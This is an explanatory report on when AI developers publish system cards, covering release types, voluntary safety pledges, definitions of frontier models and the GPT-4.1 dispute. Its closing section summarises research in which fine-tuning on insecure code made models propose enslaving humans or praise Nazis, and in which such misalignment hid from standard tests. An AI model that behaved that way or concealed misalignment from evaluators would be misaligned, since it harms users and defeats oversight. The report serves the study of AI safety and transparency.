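# Which AI model releases need full safety documentation

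## Safety reports and the kinds of model release

Companies that build large AI models publish safety reports for only some of the models they release. The usual form is the system card, a public document describing how the developer tested a model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both use that name, while some developers call much the same document a "model card". Voluntary pledges, the companies' own safety policies and a few recent laws set different conditions for which releases need a report.

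Critics want AI companies to publish a safety report for every meaningful release, while the companies mostly want to write full reports only when the risk may have changed since the last one. The best-known dispute was over GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without a system card. The question comes up every few weeks because developers change their models constantly and in several ways.

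### Model cards, system cards and addenda

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, before ChatGPT was released, as a short document to accompany a trained model. It would tell users what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people, for example by age, sex or skin type. They were concerned about uneven performance and use outside the intended setting, not catastrophe.

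By 2024, the term "model card" had come to cover more. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* contains test results on capabilities, safety and effects on society, along with the assessments of catastrophic risk that the company had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published policy on severe risks. These documents have since grown very long. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards and reports that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. The documents also differ in purpose. Some consist largely of capability benchmarks, others give more room to safety tests or the release decision, and the number of tests ranges from a handful to dozens. A document's title is therefore weak evidence of its contents. "Full safety documentation" describes only a system card or equivalent that gives results for the exact model the developer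 is releasing, including results on dangerous capabilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is a good example of a safety report. It is a single card that covers a fast model, a slower reasoning model, a router that picks between them, and smaller versions that take over once a user reaches a usage limit. It includes results on disallowed content, flattery of users, invented facts, deception and jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. It also records OpenAI's decision to treat the reasoning model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and to switch on the matching safeguards. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

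An addendum is a short report that adds results for a changed model to an existing card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported new scores for disallowed content, jailbreaks and image inputs, and referred readers to the GPT-5 card for the safeguards, which were "largely the same". It covered severe risks in one paragraph. OpenAI kept the High rating for biology and chemistry, and judged from tests of near-final versions that GPT-5.1 had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The addendum did not include the scores behind that judgement. It was still useful because it reported changes that the GPT-5 card could not have covered: the new reasoning model did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, and worse on self-harm prompts with images.

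The tests a developer reran on the new model distinguish a full safety report from an addendum more reliably than length does. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes itself as an addendum to the Claude 4 card of May 2025, yet it runs past twenty pages and has sections on biological risk, autonomy, cyber capabilities and third-party assessments.

Developers also revise cards after publishing them. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, reworked parts of it on September 9, and added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22.

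### Testing, releasing and publishing

A developer tests a model, decides whether and to whom to release it, and publishes what it found in a system card. These are separate acts, but people debating safety documentation often confuse them. They may treat a missing report as proof that the developer ran no tests, or treat a developer's assurance that it ran tests as an answer to requests for the results.

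Safety testing, reporting and general release do not always happen together. Anthropic published a long card for Claude Mythos Preview after deciding, because of the model's large jump in capabilities, not to make it generally available. A limited set of partners got access for defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI released GPT-5's "pro" setting, which uses more computing power on each question, without rerunning the safety evaluations, reasoning that the results for the underlying model were strong proxies. OpenAI disclosed this in the card, so readers can at least judge the reasoning. For the earlier o3-pro, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* refer readers to the card for o3, since the underlying model is the same.

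The extent of testing also varies between releases. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub model summaries that it used only automated tests to check the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 for chemical and biological weapons capabilities. It skipped the tests with human experts and participants because Haiku 5.5 is not at the frontier.

Checking continues after release. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The release notes describe the withdrawal in one sentence.

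A rule on safety reports has to specify what developers must do. A requirement to test models does not by itself require developers to publish a report, and a developer could meet a loosely worded requirement to publish by reprinting old results.

### How developers make and change a model

In pre-training, the developer runs a huge amount of text and other data through a network and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the data well. In post-training, the developer turns the resulting model into an assistant by training it further on good answers and rewarding the behaviour it wants. Much of a model's safety training happens at this stage. Reasoning models also learn to work through a problem before they answer, through reinforcement learning (training by reward). For example, OpenAI made low flattery part of the reward for GPT-5. The fast GPT-5 model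 scored 0.052 on the company's test of flattery, where lower is better, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o.

A developer can post-train an existing model again without repeating pre-training, and the new version may behave significantly differently. A developer can also use distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to get much of its ability at a lower running cost. The smaller model may not retain the larger one's safe behaviour to the same extent as its ability.

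Other changes, such as edits to the system prompt, do not alter the model's weights. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company periodically updates the prompt for its own Claude apps, but those updates do not apply to the API, the interface through which developers build Claude into other software. OpenAI regards system prompts as easy to modify but weaker in effect than post-training. Their effect can still be sizeable. On Anthropic's test of whether a model treats opposing political views alike, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86.2% through the API with no added instructions and 95.7% on claude.ai, where it had the company's system prompt.

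Developers also put safeguards around the model, such as automated filters that detect and block attempts to get help with weapons. Models with the same version number can have different safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but gave Sonnet 5.5 the safeguards of the older Opus 5 instead of the broader set it uses for Opus 5.5.

OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list for developers, includes many even smaller changes. In February 2026 the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and said the weights were unchanged. In September it fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images. Hardly anyone would call that fix a new model, but OpenAI evidently thought it could change results, because it recommended that customers who rely on images rerun their own evaluations.

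### The kinds of release

Five kinds of release follow from all this, and one model can belong to several of them.

A new flagship is the developer's leading general model, such as GPT-6 Astra. A model called a flagship does not always get a full safety report. OpenAI presented GPT-5.1 as the newest flagship of the GPT-5 family in November 2025 but documented it with the short addendum. A month later, it presented GPT-5.2 as the newest flagship.

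A preview is a model that outsiders can use although the developer has not declared it finished or opened it to everyone. Some previews go to very few people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) is dated June 26, when a small group of trusted partners got the models first at the US government's request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on July 9 with the wider release. Other previews are open to far more people, such as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI put into its API in February 2025 as a "research preview".

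An update changes a deployed model but keeps its name or its place in the product. A snapshot is one fixed version, usually with a date in its name, so that customers can stay on the version they know. A model's name can mislead because different versions may share it. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying users a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while users of its coding tool, Codex, stayed on the old one. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on that update, labels the versions "July" and "August" to tell them apart.

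Smaller variants are the faster and cheaper members of a model family, with names such as mini, nano or Haiku. They can still be widely used. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4 mini to ChatGPT's free users, and to paying users who had reached their limit on the larger model.

Specialised models are built for one kind of work, such as coding, speech, images, biology or security research. A narrow purpose does not guarantee low risk. OpenAI built protections against High cyber capability for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, before any of its general-purpose models had them. The first general-purpose model to have them was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which is covered in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

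Any rule that exempts one kind of release and covers another is hard to apply when a release fits both kinds. GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini is specialised, because it is a voice model. It is also a smaller variant, which OpenAI describes as distilled, and OpenAI released it alongside an update to the larger voice model.

### Twelve months of releases at OpenAI

OpenAI's changelog lists 42 new model names from November 2025 through October 2026. This count includes each name once, when it first appears as a release, and covers the chat models behind ChatGPT. It excludes dated snapshots, second names for the same model, and updates that kept an existing name.

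| Group | New model names | Number |
|---|---|---|
| General and chat | GPT-5.1 and its chat model; GPT-5.2 and its chat model; the GPT-5.3 chat model; GPT-5.4, 5.4 Pro, 5.4 mini and 5.4 nano; GPT-5.5 and 5.5 Pro; chat-latest; GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna; GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna; GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | 20 |
| Speech and audio | GPT-Realtime-1.5, 2, 2.1 and 2.1 mini; GPT-Realtime-Translate; GPT-Realtime-Whisper; GPT-Audio-1.5; GPT-Transcribe; GPT-Live-Transcribe; GPT-Live-1 | 10 |
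| Coding | GPT-5.1-Codex, Codex-Mini and Codex-Max; GPT-5.2-Codex; GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 |
| Images | GPT-Image-1.5 and 2; GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst and Flare | 4 |
| Biology and security | GPT-Rosalind; GPT-6 Rosalind; GPT-5.6 Cyber | 3 |

A different counting rule would change the total slightly. For example, endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a third-party list, also includes GPT-5.2 Pro, which has no release entry in the changelog.

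At least 15 of the 42 have a safety document. Seven are the subject of a full card: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, the three GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6 Astra. Two more, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, are in the appendix to the Astra card. Another six have an addendum or an update to an older card: GPT-5.1 and its chat model, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Rosalind. This count comes from comparing the names in the changelog with OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and the other models, the newest titles on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, and a copy of an older OpenAI safety page at ConductAtlas.

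Fifteen is a minimum, because some of the other 27 may also have safety documentation. A card can cover models that its title does not name, as the GPT-5 card did, and the match does not include every card OpenAI has published. Finding out how many of the 27 have no document at all would require checking each one against OpenAI's complete list of cards.

The models also changed more often than the count of 42 names suggests. Six times in the same twelve months, OpenAI switched one of the names that developers use for ChatGPT's current chat model to a newer version. OpenAI documents some updates that don't get a new name. The August switch coincided with the report that distinguished the July and August versions of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI also lists documents for October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

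Forty-two names in a year is three or four a month, and the pace has not slowed. The site endoflife.date lists six more between November 4 and November 19, 2026. If OpenAI had written a separate card for each of the 42, at the average length Campsie and colleagues found, the cards would have totaled about 1.3 million words, and few people would have read them. That is a fair argument against writing a full card every time, but a much weaker one against writing a document the length of the GPT-5.1 addendum.

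## What the voluntary pledges count as a significant release

The large AI companies promised to publish safety reports before any law required them to. They made these promises at the White House in July and September 2023, under a G7 code in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Six companies also signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Each of the older promises contains a few words that limit it to some models, and those words differ in important ways. Critics cite these promises when a model comes out without a system card, sometimes as if they applied to every release.

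### What the companies signed

The White House commitments of July 21, 2023 come closest to a promise of full safety documentation. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists the seven signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the sixth of the eight commitments in the official text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), the companies promise reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should give the company's safety evaluations, including those on dangerous capabilities as far as it can responsibly publish them. It should also cover the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

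"Within scope" refers to a clause near the top of the document. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause gives the example of models more powerful than any "currently released", and lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 among the released models. A company therefore owes a report only on a release that is new, significant, public and more powerful than the frontier. The document explains the comparison with the frontier but does not define "significant".

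Eight more companies signed in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), makes the same promise of reports but applies it to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The July wording compared new models with those of the whole industry, so it could have required very little of a company that was far behind OpenAI and might never release a model more powerful than all the others.

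The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is looser. It calls for organisations to publish transparency reports for "all new significant releases of advanced AI systems", where "advanced" means "the most advanced", but it names no models and sets no date for the comparison. Unlike the other pledges, it also calls for organisations to keep their reports up to date. A company following the code should therefore revise a deployed model's original report when an update makes the report out of date, even if the update is too small to count as a significant new release.

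In May 2024, sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024). They define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and all their commitments about models apply only to frontier ones. This definition is slightly broader than "more powerful than", because a model that only matches the best also counts.

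The Seoul promise itself is weaker, though, because nothing in the text commits signatories to publish a report when they release a model. They agreed to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, to publish a safety framework, and to be open about how they put these commitments into practice. They made an exception for information that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighs the benefit to society of disclosing it. They also affirmed a list of current best practices, including public reporting on a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.

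### A fixed line or a moving one

The phrase "current industry frontier" in the July 2023 text can mean either the best models of July 2023, permanently (a fixed line), or the best models on the day a company releases a new one (a moving line). The choice of reading made no practical difference in July 2023, but in most cases it now decides whether a release counts as significant.

Anthropic signed the July text, and it does not place Claude Haiku 5.5 at the frontier. On the fixed-line reading, the comparison is with GPT-4 and Claude 2. A small model of 2026 is far more capable than either, so Haiku 5.5 is in scope, and Anthropic has promised a report if the release is also new, significant and public. On the moving-line reading, the comparison is with the best models of 2026, including Anthropic's own larger ones. Haiku 5.5 falls short of them, so Anthropic has promised nothing about it.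 A typical mid-range model of 2025 or 2026 is likewise in scope on the first reading and out of scope on the second.

It also matters whether a new model is compared with the industry's models or with the company's own, especially for a company just behind the leader. Suppose a single number could measure overall capability. The industry's best model scored 100 in July 2023, and this company's best scored 80 that September. By 2026, the industry's best scores 300 and the company's best scores 260. The company now releases a flagship that scores 280 and a mid-range model that scores 200. These invented figures show how much the pledges differ in which releases they count as significant.

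| Wording | Line to pass | Flagship (280) | Mid-range model (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, fixed line | Above 100 | In scope | In scope |
| July 2023, moving line | Above 300 | Out | Out |
| September 2023, fixed line | Above 80 | In scope | In scope |
| September 2023, moving line | Above 260 | In scope | Out |
| G7 code | Among "the most advanced" | Arguable | Probably out |
| Seoul | Level with "the most advanced models" | Arguable | Out |

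If the threshold in the July text rises as the leading models improve, a company's flagship models could stay slightly behind the leader's for years, nearly as capable and nearly as dangerous, and the company would never have to publish a report. That is hard to reconcile with the text's introduction, where the White House describes testing products before release and publishing the results as a duty of the companies.

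Commentary from 2023 does not settle which reading is right. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, wrote that the commitments would not apply to systems no more capable than GPT-4. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) took them to cover only the next generation of generative models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* said they covered forthcoming models superior to those then available. All three sound like the fixed-line reading, but they appeared when both readings gave the same answer, so there was no reason to choose between them.

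The wording supports a fixed line. "Currently released" most naturally refers to the date of the document, and it would be odd to define a moving line by naming models that would soon be surpassed. The word "significant" is also more useful if the line is fixed, because nearly every general-purpose model now clears the 2023 bar and a second filter is needed to narrow the scope. If the line moves, a model is in scope only if it is more powerful than every model already released, and few such releases would be insignificant, except perhaps a slight update to the leading model.

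It is also reasonable to read the threshold as one that rises as models improve. The named models appear only as an example, and people in the field normally use "frontier" for something that advances. The companies also meant the commitments to last until regulation replaced them, which could take years. They probably did not intend to promise a full report on every cheap model they would release in that time.

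The fixed-line reading is the better one, but it would not oblige companies to report on every release. Companies could still dispute the meaning of "significant", which the text does not clarify. A company could accept that Haiku 5.5 is in scope as a "frontier" model and still maintain that releasing a small model is not significant.

### Who decides, and what counts as a release

In practice the companies decide which models are in scope, because none of the 2023 and 2024 pledges appoints anyone to judge this or specifies a benchmark for "overall more powerful" or "most advanced". This matters most for models that are strong in one area and weak in others. CNAS thought that narrow systems without GPT-4's breadth would probably fall outside the July commitments. A coding or biology model might therefore be exempt even if it were the most dangerous model in its field.

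The Seoul signatories agreed to set their risk thresholds, the points at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, with input from trusted actors such as their home governments. That input does not cover whether a model is a frontier model, and if a company decides that its model is not one, the Seoul commitments do not apply to it. The G7 governments promised to develop proposals for monitoring whether organisations follow their code.

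Companies can also judge for themselves whether the White House commitments are still in force. The signatories intended them to remain in effect until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The text does not specify which country's regulations count, or whether a state law would. A company now subject to the EU's or California's rules could argue that its 2023 promise has lapsed, and a critic could reply that those rules cover different models.

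The White House commitments promise reports for "public releases", so giving a model to a few selected partners fairly clearly does not trigger one. OpenAI published a report for its limited preview of GPT-5.6, although this wording would not have required it. A preview that anybody can sign up for seems to be a public release, and the commitments contain no exception for models that a developer labels "experimental" or "beta".

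The G7 code has no such restriction and refers simply to "releases", which could include a release to selected customers. The Seoul text uses "deploy" instead, and its signatories agree to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. A limited deployment could therefore require an assessment, but the company would not have to publish a separate report on it.

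It is harder to tell whether the pledges cover updates to existing models. In the July text, the companies promise to red-team their models (attack them in search of weaknesses) before "major public releases of new models", where "new" clearly describes the model. In "new significant model public releases", "new" may describe only the release. On that reading, a much-changed version of an existing model could need a report. The drafters may not have intended any difference, but the wording could support either a company that says an update needs no report or a critic who says it does.

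### The claim that Google broke its promises

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. In April 2025, Nolan and Kahn described the omission in the Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* as an apparent violation of the White House, G7 and Seoul promises. They judged that the White House commitments almost certainly covered the model.

They were probably right about the scope on either reading of the clause. The model was well beyond GPT-4. Google also advertised it as its most capable yet and as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it is hard to argue that it was not also past the industry frontier of 2025. By the same description, it is among "the most advanced" systems in the G7 code.

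The Seoul part of the accusation is weaker. Google had affirmed public reporting as a best practice, but the Seoul text does not require a report for each release. Nolan and Kahn also suggested that Google might be in breach because it did not answer their questions about whether British or American government evaluators had tested the model. The signatories promised to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in their risk assessments, "if at all". A general account in a safety framework might satisfy that promise, which does not clearly require an answer about each model.

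A Google DeepMind spokesperson first told Fortune on April 2 that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". Google had still not published a model card when the article appeared a week later. In the remarks that Fortune quoted, Google did not argue that the model was too weak, too minor or too experimental for the pledges to cover.

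Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, complained more broadly in the same article that major labs' safety reporting was failing to keep pace with "their actual model releases", although they had promised to produce the reports. That criticism is fair for leading models. If he meant every release, it goes further than the pledges do, since a company can interpret every pledge as excluding most of its smaller models. Bankston also said that lawmakers should set clear, enforceable requirements if companies kept falling short, and the vagueness of the pledges is a good argument for doing so.

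### The 2026 accord

The newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not fix the wording. President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president signed it on September 29, 2026. The accord is not limited to AI that is smarter than people. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

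The accord concerns companies "training and deploying frontier models". Neither *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), which quotes or paraphrases most of the two-page text, nor *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a definition of a frontier model. These companies are to have internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. In webindia123's paraphrase, the controls monitor "their models" during training and deployment, which could mean all of a company's models, including small ones, or only its frontier models.

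Neither account mentions a duty to publish a safety report. The internal team and the auditors report to the board committee. A release triggers no specific requirement, because monitoring is supposed to run throughout training and deployment. A company could therefore comply fully with the accord without publishing a system card for its next model.

In December the six companies agreed to the deadlines listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. None of the five items specifies a model or a kind of release, or sets a deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The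 January standards would be an obvious place to specify which models count, but they are internal, so each company could define this differently.

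## Two meanings of "frontier model" and the GPT-4.1 dispute

The pledges apply mainly to frontier models. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, it explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Whether that was true depends on how the term is defined. A frontier model can be defined in a relative sense, as one at or beyond the level of the best existing models, or in an absolute sense, as one above a fixed threshold regardless of what other models can do.

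### The relative and absolute senses

As the pledges show, the relative sense can involve comparing a model with the developer's own models or with the whole industry's. The comparison might also include models that only the company can use. In this sense, a model can stop being a frontier model as soon as a better one comes out, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

In the absolute sense, a frontier model is one that exceeds a fixed threshold, usually for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. Some laws set their thresholds this way. A model that exceeds the threshold continues to qualify, so the number of frontier models only grows. In the relative sense, only a handful of models qualify at any time.

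The two meanings suit different concerns. If the concern is a danger that no earlier model posed, it makes sense to watch the leading models, since a weaker new model probably adds little risk. Other dangers begin at a certain level of ability and persist however far the leading models advance. For example, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be no safer after another company released a better model.

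### How GPT-4.1 came out without a card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, along with smaller mini and nano versions, to developers only, through the API. *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* presents it as a large improvement on GPT-4o. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in software projects, GPT-4.1 completed 54.6% of the tasks and GPT-4o 33.2%. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because they would not run on its systems; counting those as failures lowers GPT-4.1's score to 52.1%. GPT-4.1 could take in up to a million tokens (the fragments of words that models read), compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o. OpenAI called it a leading model for coding and considerably better at powering agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

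An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing, and that companies publish them voluntarily. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, argued that GPT-4.1's performance gains made a report more important, because a more sophisticated model could pose a higher risk.

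OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with the best models, while Woodside focused on how much it had changed from the previous model. Woodside's comparison is more useful to a business about to switch from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

OpenAI gave a fuller defence later that month, when a reporter working on CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* asked about its policy. A spokesperson cited the Preparedness Framework, which focuses on any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 post containing the White House clause about models more powerful than "the current industry frontier".

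These are different tests, and a model could pass one and fail the other. The framework's thresholds are fixed levels of dangerous ability, so a model well behind the industry's leaders could still reach one. The 2023 clause compares models with each other. It supports OpenAI's position only if the standard for comparison moves as newer models are released, since GPT-4.1 outperforms even GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4.

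In a post on X that CyberScoop quoted, Adler separately objected that OpenAI had not been clear about backing off an earlier commitment to test fine-tuned models, meaning existing models with some further training. Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether OpenAI needed to test them.

In mid-May, OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, starting with paying users. In the announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reposted (Willison (2025)), OpenAI called it "a specialized model" for coding and following instructions. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, now gave reasons for treating it differently from a frontier model. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*, Heidecke wrote that GPT-4.1 built on the safety work for GPT-4o and matched it on standard safety tests. He said the model added no new modalities (kinds of input or output,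 such as sound) or ways of interacting with it, and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence", referring to one of OpenAI's reasoning models.

The same day, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results for its models. Neowin's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT following user demand* notes that the hub began with only a subset of the company's safety evaluations. GPT-4.1 now had some public safety scores, a month after developers started using it, but a page of standard scores is less than full safety documentation. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, after nine months there, but kept it in the API.

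### OpenAI's argument, step by step

OpenAI never set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but Heidecke's remarks and the spokesperson's statement fit together roughly like this:

1. OpenAI has already assessed a stronger model, o3.
2. GPT-4.1 adds no new modality or way of interacting.
3. GPT-4.1 does as well as GPT-4o on standard safety tests.
4. So GPT-4.1 adds no new severe risk.
5. A model that adds no new severe risk does not need its own system card.

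**A stronger model.** The timing was awkward. When GPT-4.1 came out, o3 had not. ITPro's *OpenAI wants developers using its new GPT-4.1 models* mentions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently promised it in "a couple of weeks". OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) is dated April 16, two days after GPT-4.1's release. Until then, the strongest OpenAI models that outsiders could read about were older ones such as o1 and o3-mini, and GPT-4.1 was not clearly weaker than those at everything:

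| Test | GPT-4.1 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 48.1% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| Coding exercises (Aider polyglot, whole files) | 51.6% | 64.6% | 66.7% |

These figures come from OpenAI's launch announcement, which did not include o3. They mostly support Heidecke. GPT-4.1 trailed the older reasoning models badly in mathematics and clearly in science, and whether it led in coding depended on the test. It is unlikely to have beaten o3 overall. The coding exception still matters because skill at working on real software is relevant to cyberattacks, and general "intelligence" is a poor guide to one particular skill.

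A bigger problem with using o3 as the comparison is that assessing a stronger model puts a rough ceiling on what a weaker one can do but doesn't show how readily the weaker one will do it. Someone seeking prohibited help may get more from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses. StrongReject, an academic test, measures how safely a model responds to the jailbreaks that work best against it, with higher scores being safer. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.87 for o1 and 0.37 for GPT-4o, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports 0.23 for GPT-4.1.

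This matters less for the worst harms. If o3 could not seriously help with a biological weapon even without its refusals, GPT-4.1 very probably could not either. The premise is sound for these harms as long as OpenAI's tests measured what o3 could do when it didn't refuse.

**GPT-4.1 added no new way of interacting** in the ordinary sense, since it did not gain speech or video output. But OpenAI advertised a context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) nearly eight times as large as GPT-4o's, big enough for more than eight copies of the code for React, a widely used programming library. OpenAI also doubled the maximum length of an answer, to 32,768 tokens. A model that can read a whole codebase at once might be better at finding security holes in it, and tests of GPT-4o could not show how much better. Nobody has shown that the longer context made GPT-4.1 dangerous, but asking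 only whether a model adds a new way of interacting will miss this kind of change.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 card includes GPT-4o's scores from February 2025, which allow a rough comparison with GPT-4.1. On jailbreaks that human testers wrote, GPT-4o scored 0.97 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96, according to VentureBeat. On conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's, GPT-4o scored 0.68 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. Those results are close enough to call parity. On StrongReject, however, GPT-4o scored only 0.37 and GPT-4.1 did much worse, at 0.23. OpenAI may have changed the test or updated GPT-4o between February and May, so the comparison is not conclusive. A short addendum with both models' results side by side would have made parity easy to judge.

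OpenAI has since published that sort of comparison for a fast chat model. *GPT-5.5 Instant* includes a table that compares the model's scores on disallowed content with those of three earlier Instant models and marks the statistically significant changes. Between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, the score fell from 0.867 to 0.703 on gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 on sexual content. A customer told only that the new model was about as safe as the old one would not have learned of these declines.

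The evidence suggests that GPT-4.1 most likely added no new severe risk. OpenAI still had reason to publish a system card, because system cards also cover everyday failures that can matter to customers without being catastrophic. The lack of new severe risk is a good reason not to repeat expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, but a weak reason to hold back ordinary safety results for a month.

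### What outside researchers found

Outsiders began testing GPT-4.1 within days of its release. A typical system card would have covered only some of what they found, though people sometimes cite their results as proof that OpenAI should have written one.

The most dramatic results come from training GPT-4.1 further. Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI reported in a talk on April 23, 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*, that GPT-4.1 reacted worse than GPT-4o to training on insecure code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) later published the full study, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's answer contained a security flaw it did not mention. They then asked the models eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.

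In some answers, the fine-tuned models proposed enslaving humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice. GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. The researchers discarded incoherent answers and counted those scoring below 30 as misaligned, according to Betley and colleagues' supplement. About 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, as were about 50% of the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The effect did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on the same insecure code with a user openly asking for it, perhaps for teaching.

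This is evidence about what a customer might get after fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on bad data, not evidence that the model OpenAI released was misaligned. The concern is realistic because OpenAI offers fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 through its API. Betley and colleagues caution, however, that their questions may not predict practical harm. The problem also occurs in other models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the secure and insecure training on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 30 answers to each question, and found that alignment fell in all four after the insecure training.

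A system card probably would not have warned anyone. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 card, published less than seven weeks before GPT-4.1's release, gives results for OpenAI's own model and not for versions that customers have retrained. Standard tests can also miss misalignment caused by fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on a mix of insecure code and examples of harmless, helpful behaviour could look aligned on standard questions. With a system prompt about coding, however, GPT-4.1 gave more misaligned answers as the share of insecure code in the mix rose.

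OpenAI did take the subject seriously. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study co-written by Heidecke, reproduced the effect with other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. The study came out in June 2025, two months after GPT-4.1's release. A card published in April could have mentioned the risk, since the original finding about GPT-4o dates from February, but doing so would have been unusual at the time.

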